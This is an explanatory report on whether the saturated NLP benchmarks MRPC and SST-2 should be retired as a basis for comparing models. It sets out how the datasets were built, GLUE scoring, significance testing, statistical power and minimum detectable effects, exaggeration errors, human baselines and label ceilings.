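# Should Saturated NLP Benchmarks Such as MRPC and SST-2 Be Retired as a Basis for Comparing Models?

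## MRPC, SST-2 and how models are compared on them

MRPC and SST-2 are small English benchmarks, or datasets with scoring rules, that researchers in natural language processing (NLP) have long used to compare language models. MRPC, the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus, contains pairs of sentences from the news, and the task is to decide whether they mean the same thing. SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, contains sentences from film reviews to be classified as positive or negative.

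In 2020, Card, Henderson and colleagues calculated in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that MRPC and SST-2 had become too small to measure further progress against the best models, and they advised researchers to choose larger datasets. In this report, retiring a benchmark means no longer using it as evidence that one model is better than another. A retired dataset can still be used in teaching or as a quick check that a training script works. The usual reason for proposing retirement is saturation, when the best models score near a benchmark's ceiling and researchers can no longer reliably tell them apart.

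The size of a test set matters because people use the score to estimate how well a model would do on other examples of the same kind. SST-2's test set, the examples that researchers hold back for the final score, has 1,821 sentences. A model that labels 1,770 of them correctly has an accuracy of 97.2% on those sentences, but that figure is only an estimate of its accuracy on film-review sentences in general. Another 1,821 sentences, gathered in the same way, would have given a slightly different score. If two models differ by less than scores typically vary between such samples, the higher score is weak evidence of a better model.

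### MRPC

Paraphrases are hard to collect because people seldom set out to write the same thing twice. For *Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases*, Dolan and Brockett (2005) used news, where several articles cover the same event. They began with 32,408 clusters of web articles and about 13 million candidate sentence pairs. They kept only articles whose authors and copyright holders they could identify, and only pairs whose sentences were similar in length, shared at least three words, and differed by more than spelling and light editing. This left 49,375 pairs.

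Dolan and Brockett then trained a classifier on 10,000 other pairs labelled by two annotators. They skewed it towards accepting too many pairs because they wanted near misses as well as true paraphrases. It accepted 20,574, from which they drew 5,801 at random for human judgement. Two judges read each pair and a third broke ties. The judges found 3,900 of the pairs, or 67%, "semantically equivalent".

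That phrase had a loose meaning. Both judges accepted a pair in which the first sentence says that Charles O. Prince, 53, "was named as Mr. Weill's successor", while the second adds that Prince was Weill's longtime confidant. A strict standard would have excluded the pair for the extra fact, but it would also have left little except near-identical sentences. The judges did reject a pair about a woman named Slough, in which one sentence gave her birth date and age and the other described her as the oldest living American when she died. Each judge largely decided where to draw the line, and the two agreed on 84% of pairs on average. Agreement fell when Dolan and Brockett tried to make the task more concrete, for instance by adding checkboxes.

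The selection process also limits what an MRPC score can estimate. The three-word rule excludes paraphrases with no words in common, and the remaining pairs are ones that a 2005 classifier selected as plausible. Dolan and Brockett acknowledged this bias and thought the excluded pairs were in many ways the most interesting. An MRPC score therefore estimates performance on news sentence pairs that would have passed these filters, which is a much narrower population than paraphrases in general.

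### SST-2

Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) built the sentiment data for *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*. They wanted to train models that build up the sentiment of a sentence from the sentiment of its parts, so they needed labels on the parts. They took 10,662 Rotten Tomatoes review excerpts from a 2005 dataset by Bo Pang and Lillian Lee and ran them through a parser, a program that breaks sentences into their grammatical pieces. This gave 11,855 sentences and 215,154 distinct phrases.

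Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then rated every phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive. Three people judged each one. They saw phrases in random order, so that the surrounding text could not influence the rating. The labels therefore record how a sentence strikes a reader who sees it alone. (Pang and Lee's labels had recorded what the reviewer thought of the whole film, which is a different thing.)

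For the two-way task, Socher and colleagues dropped the neutral sentences, about a fifth of the data, and kept 6,920 sentences for training, 872 for validation and 1,821 for testing. Researchers hold back the validation set for choices made during development, such as when to stop training. Dropping the neutral sentences presumably makes the task easier, since it removes the cases closest to the border between positive and negative. Some of the remaining sentences still need care to classify. In one, which counts as positive, the reviewer concedes that a film has slow and repetitive parts, "but it has just enough spice to keep it interesting".

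The sizes in common use today are those of GLUE, the collection described below, as Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models, lists them:

| Benchmark | Training | Validation | Test | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| MRPC | 3,668 | 408 | 1,725 | accuracy and F1 |
| SST-2 | 67,349 | 872 | 1,821 | accuracy |

MRPC originally had no validation set, only 4,076 training pairs and 1,725 test pairs (PyTorch, *Source code for torchtext.datasets.mrpc*). The 408 validation pairs came from the original training set. SST-2's 67,349 training examples are nearly ten times the 6,920 sentences that Socher and colleagues had, so most of them must be phrases. The sample that Hugging Face shows, "hide new secretions from the parental units" (negative), is plainly a fragment. The validation and test sets match the original counts of whole sentences.

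### GLUE and its leaderboard

MRPC and SST-2 owe much of their later prominence to GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation. In *GLUE*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled nine English tasks, including judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether one sentence follows from another. They wanted to reward models that carry knowledge from one task to another, and they used existing datasets because the field had already implicitly accepted them as challenging and interesting. They left out a few older tasks, such as question classification, because systems had come so close to solving them that researchers learned little from testing on them, which is also the argument for retiring MRPC and SST-2.

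To enter, a team ran its model on the test examples and uploaded the predictions to the GLUE website, which returned a score for each task and ranked the model by the average. The site allowed two submissions a day to stop teams from tuning their models to the hidden answers, since with unlimited attempts even random changes will eventually raise a test score.

Four of the nine GLUE test sets had unpublished labels. Going by the task descriptions of Wang and colleagues, MRPC and SST-2 were not among them. Socher and colleagues had released the SST data with its splits, and the MRPC test file had been public, labels included, for years. W4ngatang's *Script for downloading data of the GLUE benchmark*, on GitHub, fetches that labelled file and writes out a copy without the labels. Researchers working on these two tasks could therefore have looked up the test labels. None of this suggests that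 teams cheated, but the submission limit gave weaker protection here than on the four private sets.

The ranking gave every task the same weight, so MRPC's 1,725 pairs counted as much as the 390,965 pairs of QQP, another paraphrase task, built from Quora questions. A few lucky answers on MRPC could therefore raise a model's average far more than the same number on QQP.

The scoring of SST-2 is plain accuracy, the share of examples that a model labels correctly. MRPC needs more care, because 68% of its pairs are equivalent, by Wang and colleagues' count, and a program that answers "equivalent" every time would get about 68% accuracy for no work. They therefore also report F1, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the pairs a model marks as equivalent that really are, and recall is the share of the truly equivalent pairs that it marks. F1 is their harmonic mean:

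$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The always-yes program has precision 0.68 and recall 1, so its F1 is about 0.81. A fairly high F1 alone is therefore weak evidence that a model can recognize paraphrases. Of the six simple models that Wang and colleagues trained on each task separately, five had MRPC accuracies between 68.5% and 69.3% and F1 scores of 0.79 to 0.81, roughly the same as the always-yes program. GLUE averages accuracy and F1 into a single MRPC score. The statistics in this report use accuracy because it has the simplest arithmetic and most of the published analysis uses it.

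The best score reported so far on a benchmark is called the state of the art, or SOTA. A paper that introduces a new model usually has a table with earlier models in the upper rows, the new one at the bottom, and the highest number in each column in bold, however small the gap. Card and colleagues went through papers on GLUE to collect claims of improvement, which they identified by a bold result together with a claim of SOTA in the text. Most of the papers reported no significance test on the test set.

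The gap can be very small. In Wang and colleagues' table of simple models, the two highest SST-2 accuracies are 90.4% and 90.2%, a difference of about four sentences out of 1,821.

### Sampling error and significance

Statisticians treat a test set as a sample from a larger population, here all the sentences that the same process of collection and labelling could have produced. A model has some true accuracy over that population, which nobody can observe. What researchers observe is its accuracy on the sample, $\hat p$, the number of correct answers divided by the number of examples $n$. The standard error measures how far $\hat p$ typically strays from the true accuracy through the luck of which examples landed in the sample:

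$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

Take SST-2. The best accuracy on the GLUE leaderboard in May 2020, according to Card and colleagues, was 97.2%. With $\hat p=0.972$ and $n=1{,}821$,

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.972\times 0.028}{1{,}821}}\approx 0.0039,$$

or 0.39 percentage points. In sentences, the model made 51 errors, and on another sample of the same size it might easily have made 44 or 58. A common rule of thumb takes about two standard errors on either side as the range of plausible values, a 95% confidence interval, which here runs from roughly 96.4% to 98.0%. The same calculation for MRPC, where the best accuracy was 92.0%, gives a standard error of 0.65 points. MRPC's test set is almost as large as SST-2's, but the formula gives a larger value as accuracy moves down from 100% towards 50%.

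Because the standard error is inversely proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, halving it on SST-2 would take four times as many sentences, about 7,300. On the 408 validation pairs of MRPC, a model with 92% accuracy has a standard error of 1.3 points, so choices that researchers make on the validation set rest on less precise estimates than the final score. The formula also assumes that the examples are independent draws. This is not quite true of SST-2, where the parser split one review excerpt into several sentences in about 1,100 cases, so the real uncertainty may be a little larger.

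These figures describe one model's score and do not apply directly to the difference between two models, so they do not justify dismissing every gap smaller than 0.39 points. Both models answer the same questions, so an unusually hard batch of sentences lowers both scores, and much of the chance variation cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. The amount that cancels depends on how often the models get the same sentences right.

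Researchers use a significance test to assess the difference between two models' scores. The null hypothesis is that the models are equally accurate over the population and that any gap in their scores is due to chance. The test yields a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. If the p-value is below a significance level the researchers fixed in advance, conventionally 0.05, they reject the null hypothesis and call the difference significant.

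Such a test gives a false positive when it finds a significant difference between two equally good models. At a significance level of 0.05, this happens in about one in twenty comparisons between equally good models, so false positives can accumulate when many teams submit to one leaderboard. A false negative occurs when one model is better and the test fails to detect it. Researchers set the false positive rate directly by choosing the significance level, but the false negative rate also depends on the size of the true difference, how often the two models' answers differ, and the number of test examples. A non-significant result on 1,725 sentence pairs may therefore mean that the models are equally good or that the test set was too small to detect the difference.

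## Statistical power and the smallest difference a test set can detect

Statistical power is the probability that a significance test detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. Suppose a new model is one percentage point more accurate than an old one over the whole population of film-review sentences. If 60 of every 100 test sets of the same kind and size would give a significant result in the new model's favour, the comparison has 60% power. The other 40 would give false negatives.

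Power depends on the size of the true difference between the models. A comparison on SST-2's 1,821 sentences will almost certainly detect a five-point gain and will usually miss a gain of 0.2 points. Researchers therefore often choose a power, conventionally 80%, and calculate the smallest true difference that a comparison would detect with that power. This is called the minimum detectable effect, or MDE. Despite the name, smaller differences are sometimes significant too, but less often.

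### McNemar's test

When two models answer the same test examples, each example has four possible outcomes. Both models can be right, both can be wrong, or only one of them can be right. Card and colleagues give the example of a benchmark with 500 test examples, on which a new model is two points more accurate than an old one and the two models agree on 90% of the examples. Agreement here means that both are right or both are wrong. On a perfectly average sample, the counts would be as follows (the split between "both right" and "both wrong" is arbitrary):

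| | Old model right | Old model wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| New model right | 300 | $n_{10}=30$ |
| New model wrong | $n_{01}=20$ | 150 |

The new model has 330 correct answers (66%) and the old one 320 (64%). The 300 examples that both models got right cancel out in the subtraction, and the 150 that both got wrong add nothing to either total. The difference in accuracy is therefore $(n_{10}-n_{01})/n = (30-20)/500$, or 2 percentage points, and it comes entirely from the 50 examples on which the models disagree.

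McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only those disagreements. If the models are equally accurate over the population, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. In $n_{10}+n_{01}$ tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads minus the number of tails has an average of zero and a variance of $n_{10}+n_{01}$. The test statistic divides the squared gap by this variance:

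$$\chi^2=\frac{(n_{10}-n_{01})^2}{n_{10}+n_{01}}$$

For two equally good models, the statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time, so a larger value is significant at the 0.05 level. Here it is $10^2/50=2.0$, with a p-value of about 0.16. The result is not significant, even though the new model really is two points better and the sample is exactly typical.

The symbols in the formula must stand for counts. Card and colleagues print it with proportions, which would give 0.004 in this case. Multiplying by the number of examples, 500, gives the correct value of 2.0.

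The version of the test above approximates the coin-toss probabilities. The "exact conditional" version calculates them directly and guarantees a false positive rate of at most 5%, but it has less power. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared the false positive rates of five versions in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 paired observations. The exact conditional version's rate stayed below 4%, so it was stricter than necessary. The approximate version's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never exceeded 5.4%. In one of the paper's medical examples, where the paired results differed for 22 of 161 patients, the approximate version gives p = 0.033 and the exact conditional version gives p = 0.053. The choice can also matter on MRPC and SST-2. Their test sets are much larger, but strong models disagree on only a few dozen examples,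 or perhaps a hundred.

### Why agreement raises power

If the gap were still ten answers on the same 500 examples, but the models disagreed on only 12 of them, 11 in favour of the new model and one against, McNemar's statistic would rise to $10^2/12=8.3$ and the p-value would fall to about 0.004. Tossing a fair coin would rarely produce a split as uneven as 11 to 1, though it could easily produce one of 30 to 20. Each disagreement that favours the old model cancels one that favours the new, so the pair adds noise without adding to the gap.

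Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, set out the algebra for a related problem, how to tell whether compressing a model makes it less accurate. Give each example a score of +1 if only the new model is right, −1 if only the old one is, and 0 if they agree. The average score is the difference in accuracy, $\delta$. The squared score is 1 on every disagreement and 0 otherwise, so its average is the disagreement rate, $d$. The variance of a single score is the average of the square minus the square of the average, $d-\delta^2$, and the standard error of the measured difference is

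$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{d-\delta^2}{n}}.$$

The MDE follows from this. A measured difference is significant when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, chance would push about half of all measurements below the threshold, and power would be 50%. For 80% power the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors higher, at 2.80. The $\delta^2$ term is usually tiny, and dropping it gives

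$$\mathrm{MDE}\approx 2.80\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

With 500 examples and 10% disagreement, the MDE is about 4.0 points, twice the gain in the example above. Halving the disagreement rate lowers it to 2.8 points. On this formula, dividing the disagreement rate by any factor helps as much as multiplying the number of examples by that factor, although researchers can seldom choose how much two models agree. Agreement also limits the accuracy gap between two models, since models that agree on 99% of examples can differ by at most one point.

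Models agree partly because the same questions are hard for them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compares the paired calculation with an unpaired one. The unpaired calculation treats the two scores as if they came from separate test sets and adds their variances. The paired calculation also subtracts twice their covariance, which is positive when the models tend to succeed on the same questions. Miller calls this reduction in variance "free" because it requires only a record of which questions each model got right.

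Pairing reduces the number of examples needed more for some pairs of models than for others. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined the top ten models on one leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions. The second- and third-placed models differed by 1.73 points, and the fifth- and sixth-placed models by 1.88 points. Detecting the first gap with 80% power would take 778 questions, while detecting the second would take 5,786. The first pair had more similar patterns of right and wrong answers, with a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.45 for the second pair. Across 40 comparisons of smaller models on four other benchmarks, the unpaired calculation required a median of 2.15 times as many examples as the paired one.

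Very small test sets can detect only large differences. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on questions of authorization, has 45 paired scenarios. The minimum detectable effect (MDE) is about 18.5 points if two agents disagree on ten of them, and 42.4 points if they disagree on all 45.

### Estimating power by simulation

The formula gives a quick approximation. Card and colleagues recommend a simulation instead, because the same procedure works for other tests and other kinds of score. For two models compared on accuracy it runs as follows:

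1. Choose the number of test examples $n$, the significance level, and the version of the test.
2. Assume a true difference in accuracy $\delta$ and an agreement rate $a$.
3. Convert these into probabilities for a single example. The new model alone is right with probability $(1-a+\delta)/2$, the old model alone with probability $(1-a-\delta)/2$, and the two agree with probability $a$. For 90% agreement and a two-point gain, the probabilities are 6%, 4% and 90%.
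4. Draw $n$ imaginary examples from these probabilities, count the disagreements in each direction, and run the test.
5. Repeat thousands of times. The share of runs in which the result is significant and favours the right model is the estimated power.

The list does not include the first model's accuracy. Once the agreement rate and the difference are known, power does not depend on whether that model scores 64% or 94%, although in practice accuracy helps to predict agreement.

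In the running example, 500 test examples give a power of about 25%, so about three out of four such experiments would miss a real two-point improvement. With 2,000 examples, power rises to nearly 80%. Card and colleagues note that 500 examples would also give adequate power if the new model were four points better instead of two, or if the models agreed on 97.5% of the examples.

The standard-error formula above gives 29% power for the 500-example case, slightly more than the simulation. Most of the gap probably comes from the version of McNemar's test used, since the exact conditional version has close to 25% power under the same assumptions.

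Simulation is more useful when no short formula exists. McNemar's test does not apply to MRPC's F1, for instance, because F1 is not an average over examples. Card and colleagues suggest a randomization test, which repeatedly swaps the two models' answers on random examples to see how large a gap chance can produce. To estimate the test's power, a researcher has to assume how the models' answers overlap within each class and how common each class is. *How Many Samples Do We Need?* (Basile, Sarvazyan and González, 2026) introduces a Python library that makes such simulations easier and estimates minimum detectable effects, and reports that many NLP evaluations are still underpowered.

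### Estimating how often models agree

Every power estimate above depends on an assumed agreement rate. Researchers who can run both models on the validation set can measure the rate there instead. To check whether this works, Card and colleagues obtained agreement figures for 144 models submitted to SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Agreement on the validation set correlated with agreement on the test set at 0.99. They then compared each submission with the best earlier one and predicted from validation results that 19 submissions would have at least 80% power. On the test set, 14 of the 19 (74%) were significantly better, roughly as expected.

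The method is less precise when the validation set is small. MRPC's validation set has 408 pairs, so two models that agree on 94% of them would disagree on only about 24. The method also fails when a team cannot run the earlier model, or when heavy tuning on the validation set has inflated a model's score there.

For GLUE, Card and colleagues instead predicted agreement from accuracy. They collected the test-set predictions of ten strong models: four versions of ELECTRA, along with BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet, ALBERT, T5 and BAM. They did not have the correct labels, but on a two-way task they did not need them to measure agreement. Two models that give the same answer are either both right or both wrong. The ten models form 45 pairs, and comparing each pair on six two-way tasks gave 270 observations. A linear regression on these produced

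$$\text{agreement}=0.41+0.58\times\text{lower accuracy}-0.47\times\text{accuracy difference},$$

with accuracies written as proportions. "Lower accuracy" is that of the weaker model in the pair. More accurate models agree more, since fewer errors leave less room to disagree, and models whose accuracies lie far apart agree less.

The two accuracy terms account for 97% of the variation in agreement ($R^2 = 0.97$), but that figure probably overstates how reliable the regression is. Each model appears in nine pairs on every task, so the 270 observations contain much less information than 270 independent ones would. A straight line is also slightly wrong near perfect accuracy, because it predicts 99.6% agreement between two perfect models, which would have to agree on every example. An error of 0.4 points is trivial when models disagree on 10% of examples, but it matters more on SST-2, where the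 predicted disagreement is only about 2.5%.

Outsiders cannot rerun the regression because it depends on GLUE predictions that Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) could not share. They did publish their code, as *NLP power analysis*.

### The smallest detectable gains on MRPC and SST-2

With an agreement rate for each accuracy, Card and colleagues could solve for the MDE against the best model on each task in May 2020. For MRPC, where the best accuracy was 92.0%, the regression predicts about 94.2% agreement with a slightly better model. (This uses the unrounded coefficients, 0.4142, 0.5819 and 0.4662. At this scale the rounding matters.) The disagreement rate is 5.8%, and the formula for the standard error gives

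$$2.80\sqrt{\frac{0.058-0.0162^2}{1{,}725}}\approx 0.0162,$$

or 1.62 percentage points, the value that Card and colleagues report. They used a more elaborate exact test for most tasks, but the short formula reproduces the result here.

On MRPC, the models would disagree on about 100 of the 1,725 sentence pairs, and the new model would have to be right on roughly 64 of those and wrong on 36 to reach the MDE. On SST-2, where the MDE is 1.02 points, the models would disagree on about 45 sentences, and the new model would have to be right on 32 and wrong on 13. That net gain of 19 sentences would remove more than a third of the best model's 51 errors.

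Card and colleagues also calculated MDEs in two other ways. The first uses default assumptions that Peter Lachenbruch proposed in 1992 for planning studies without prior data. It gives a midpoint, a lower bound for the most favourable agreement between the models, and an upper bound for the least favourable. The second treats the two models' scores as independent rather than paired. All the MDEs below are in percentage points. WNLI tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, and QNLI tests whether it can tell if a sentence contains the answer to a question.

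| Benchmark | Test examples | Best accuracy | MDE, regression | MDE, default (bounds) | MDE, unpaired |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WNLI | 147 | 94.5% | 5.26 | 5.42 (5.36–5.45) | 5.38 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 92.0% | 1.62 | 1.91 (0.45–2.48) | 2.40 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 97.2% | 1.02 | 1.10 (0.43–1.35) | 1.34 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 97.5% | 0.55 | 0.60 (0.14–0.78) | 0.77 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 91.0% | 0.11 | 0.13 (under 0.01–0.19) | 0.18 |

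Test set size explains much of the variation in MDE. QNLI has three times as many test examples as SST-2 at almost the same best accuracy, and its MDE is a little over half as large. QQP has about 227 times as many examples as MRPC at a similar accuracy, and its MDE is smaller by the expected factor of $\sqrt{227}\approx 15$. MRPC and SST-2 are nearly the same size, so the difference between their MDEs comes from how often models agree. Models that are right 92% of the time can disagree on more examples than models that are right 97% of the time.

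The best model made only eight errors on WNLI. A new model would need to correct nearly all of them to reach the minimum detectable effect (MDE), so all the estimates of the MDE are about the same.

For MRPC the bounds are much wider, from 0.45 to 2.48 points. The lower bound applies when the new model gets right everything the old one did, plus some more examples. Every disagreement then favours the new model, and about eight disagreements are enough for 80% power, whatever the size of the test set. Eight of MRPC's 1,725 test examples is 0.46%. The upper bound is close to the unpaired estimate and corresponds roughly to two models whose errors are independent.

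Two strong models trained separately fall between these two extremes. They share many errors, so the upper bound is too pessimistic, but the new model also usually gets some examples wrong that the old one got right. The regression predicts 36 such losses on MRPC, which is far from zero. The lower bound may be more accurate for a model that has been changed only slightly, because most of its answers will stay the same.

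Whether MRPC and SST-2 were too small to detect typical improvements depends on how much real models agree. Papers that claimed a new state of the art reported average gains of around 0.6 points on each dataset. That is below the smallest detectable difference under the regression, default midpoint and unpaired estimates, but above the lower bound. For most comparisons, the regression is better evidence of agreement than the lower bound, though counting how often the two models actually disagree would be better still.

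A test set with a small MDE can detect differences that are too small to matter. On QQP, a difference of 0.11 points is about 430 question pairs, easily enough to distinguish two models statistically, whether or not the difference is important. Zhu, Mak and colleagues (2020), in *NLPStatTest*, note that two systems almost never perform exactly equally, so a large enough test set will make almost any difference significant. They recommend reporting the size of the difference and the power of the test as well as the p-value.

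### Type-M and Type-S errors

A test with low power can miss real improvements. Less obviously, when it does give a significant result, the measured difference is usually larger than the true one.

If two models disagree on 50 examples in the 500-example benchmark, a split of 31 to 19 is not significant, but a split of 32 to 18 just is. The second split is a measured gain of 2.8 points, but the true gain is 2. With 50 disagreements, any significant result in the new model's favour therefore overstates its advantage. In the simulation by Card and colleagues, significant results exaggerated the true difference by a factor of 1.9 on average, so a reader would typically see a gain of nearly four points. With 2,000 examples, the factor fell to 1.1.

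Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this exaggeration a Type-M (magnitude) error. Its size is the average absolute difference measured in significant results, divided by the true difference. A Type-S (sign) error is a significant result that favours the worse model, and its rate is the probability that a significant result does so. Card and colleagues estimate both by running the simulation described above and keeping only the significant runs.

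At 80% power, Gelman and Carlin calculate, the exaggeration factor is only 1.12 and sign errors practically never happen. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power drops below about 50%, and sign errors when it drops below about 10%. The table below applies their definitions to SST-2, with a baseline accuracy of 97.2%, the agreement rates that the regression predicts, and a normal approximation to the test:

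| True gain (points) | Power | Type-M factor | Type-S rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 5% | 8 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 14% | 2.8 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 1.8 | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 77% | 1.1 | practically 0 |

When a model's true gain on SST-2 is half a point, a significant result would very probably identify the better model but make its lead look nearly twice as large as it is. For gains of a tenth of a point, even the ranking becomes doubtful.

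*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, an article in a psychology methods journal, argues that these measures help less with designing studies and interpreting results than researchers have supposed. It recommends reporting the critical effect size, the smallest measured difference that would be significant, which is 2.8 points in the example above. It also recommends testing whether a difference exceeds some minimum worth caring about, instead of whether it exceeds zero. Lakens (2025), in the blog post *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, reports that Gelman also sees these calculations as having "rhetorical value" and would not use them in practice. The criticism concerns what researchers should calculate and report, but a significance filter on a small test set still inflates the results that pass.

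### Why a significant result does not prove high power

A significant difference does not prove that the test had enough power to detect it reliably, because an experiment with 25% power still succeeds one time in four. Readers cannot tell from the p-value that such a result was lucky. When many teams compare models on the same small benchmark, some will get a significant result even if each had a poor chance of doing so.

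As Card and colleagues warn, power calculated after an experiment from the measured difference ("post-hoc power") is only the p-value in another form. If a result is exactly on the threshold, with p = 0.05, and the true difference equals the measured one, half of all repetitions would not reach significance, so the calculated power is always about 50%. A smaller p-value always gives a higher figure. Post-hoc power is also usually too optimistic, because significant differences tend to be exaggerated. Gelman and Carlin do favour calculations after an experiment, but with a plausible true difference taken from outside it, such as the gains in earlier work.

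In Kotawala's example from HellaSwag, a much larger benchmark where models choose the most plausible continuation of a text, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B differed by 0.46 points over 10,042 examples. The difference is significant at the 0.05 level under the approximate McNemar's test (p = 0.049) but not under the exact conditional version (p = 0.054). The benchmark would need about twice as many examples to have 80% power to detect a true gap of that size.

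## How far scores on MRPC and SST-2 can still rise

Detecting a gain of one or two points is of little use if no model can still gain that much. Headroom is the distance between the best current score and the label ceiling, the highest score a model could get by answering correctly. The ceiling is below 100% because some test labels are wrong. If a pair is labeled equivalent in MRPC but the two sentences plainly differ in meaning, a model that answers correctly loses the point. If 3% of labels are wrong, the ceiling is 97%. Ambiguous examples also lower the ceiling, but each lowers it by less than a wrong label does, since a sensible model will match an arbitrary label about half the time.

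The gap between current scores and 100% overstates how far scores can still rise. The gap between model and human scores can mislead in either direction, because human scores depend on who the annotators were and what instructions they had. On MRPC, the best models have scored above humans since 2019, and scores have kept rising. A model can also reach the highest score possible on SST-2 without mastering the task, because it may still misread kinds of sentences that are rare among the 1,821 film-review sentences in the test set.

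### Human scores

In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) used crowdworkers to measure human performance on all nine GLUE tasks. Each worker read short instructions and labelled 20 practice examples, with the answers available to check. Workers needed at least 65% on the practice examples to continue, but they could correct their answers after checking. For each of MRPC and SST-2, five workers then labelled each of 500 random test examples, and the majority vote was taken as the human answer. Nangia and Bowman also tested BERT, a leading model at the time, with its full training data and with much less.

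| | SST-2 accuracy | MRPC accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human majority vote | 97.8% | 80.8% |
| BERT, all training data | 94.9% | 85.4% |
| BERT, 1,000 training examples | 90.4% | 78.5% |
| BERT, 500 training examples | 88.1% | 74.0% |
| Humans, where all five agreed | 100.0% | 90.2% |
| BERT, on the same examples | 97.5% | 88.9% |

Nangia and Bowman call their estimate conservative. On CoLA, the GLUE task about grammaticality, linguistics PhD students in an earlier study scored 4.9 points higher than these crowdworkers. The sample is also small. On SST-2, the human vote missed 11 of 500 sentences, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 96.5% to 99.1% for human accuracy. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) also calls the human baselines for SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, unreliable and notes that some rest on only 100 test examples per task.

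### Why a model can outscore its annotators

On MRPC, BERT beat the human vote by 4.6 points overall but trailed it by 1.3 points on the pairs where all five workers agreed. Its advantage must therefore come from the pairs on which the workers disagreed.

On such pairs a model can do well by predicting the usual label. Suppose each reader has a 70% chance of calling a certain kind of pair equivalent, and the label is the majority vote of three readers, as it effectively was in MRPC, where a third judge broke ties between the first two. The label will be "equivalent" 78% of the time. Another reader will match it about 61% of the time, and a majority vote of five other readers will match it about 69% of the time. A model that always answers "equivalent" for this kind of pair will match it 78% of the time, even though it judges no individual pair better than the readers do.

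A model needs training examples to learn which labels are usual. When trained on 1,000 examples, BERT scored lower on MRPC than human workers who had only 20. Some of what a model learns may be superficial. *Contextualizing the Limits of Model & Evaluation Dataset Curation* (2023) found that MRPC's labels correlate with how much vocabulary the two sentences share. If the original judges made consistent mistakes, a model can learn those too and score above the label ceiling.

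### Top scores since 2020

*Bag of Tricks for Effective Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the top of the GLUE leaderboard as of 1 January 2022. Their model, Vega v1, had the highest score on SST-2, at 97.9%, and tied with another model for the highest on MRPC, at 92.6% accuracy and 94.5% F1. The paper describes Vega v1 as the first model to exceed human performance on SST-2. Its margin over the human baseline is 0.1 points, which equals half a sentence out of the 500 used to measure human performance.

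In the 20 months after the figures that Card and colleagues used, the best accuracy rose by 0.6 points on MRPC and 0.7 on SST-2, or about 10 pairs and 13 sentences. Each gain is too small for a single comparison to detect reliably. The SST-2 gain may also be overstated, because the starting figure may not have been the best score at the time. All eight GLUE accuracies that Card and colleagues list as the best on each task match one leaderboard entry, an ALBERT model, so they are apparently the scores of the model with the best average. T5, one of the models whose predictions they collected, has a higher SST-2 accuracy, 97.5%, in Zhong and colleagues' copy of the leaderboard.

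The top score on SST-2 seems not to have changed. Wizwand's *natural language understanding* page, which aggregates benchmark results, still listed 97.9% as the best GLUE test score in June 2026, for a model called Z-Code++. This is weak evidence, since the same page also appears to list an SST-2 score of 156. The record may also be flat because teams have stopped submitting, so it does not prove that models have reached the highest possible score.

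### Wrong and ambiguous labels

No published audit seems to give a reliable error rate for either dataset's test labels. Indirect evidence suggests a good deal of ambiguity in MRPC and less in SST-2.

MRPC's original judges agreed on 84% of pairs, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.62, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. At that rate, they would have disagreed on about 276 pairs in the test set, twice as many as the best model of May 2020 got wrong. If the tie-breaking votes on those pairs had been random, no model could have predicted them better than chance, and the ceiling on accuracy would be 92%, almost exactly the same as the best scores. The votes were probably more predictable than that, so the ceiling is probably higher.

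Even when all five of the later crowdworkers who judged a pair agreed, they contradicted its MRPC label about one time in ten. Nangia and Bowman do not give the number of unanimous pairs, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. If the majority matched the label on 50% to 70% of the divided pairs, then about 53% to 77% of the sample was unanimous, and all five workers rejected the label on 5% to 7.5% of all pairs. Some of those labels are presumably wrong, but others may only reflect the loose standard of equivalence that Dolan and Brockett chose, which workers could hardly have learned from 20 examples.

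A yes-or-no label may be a poor fit for paraphrase. For *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a shared task on annotator disagreement, four people rated each of 500 Quora question pairs from −5 to 5, and the organizers kept every rating. MRPC has also been annotated a second time. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) contains the guidelines annotators used to mark the types of paraphrase in MRPC's pairs, but they were building a typology, not counting labeling mistakes.

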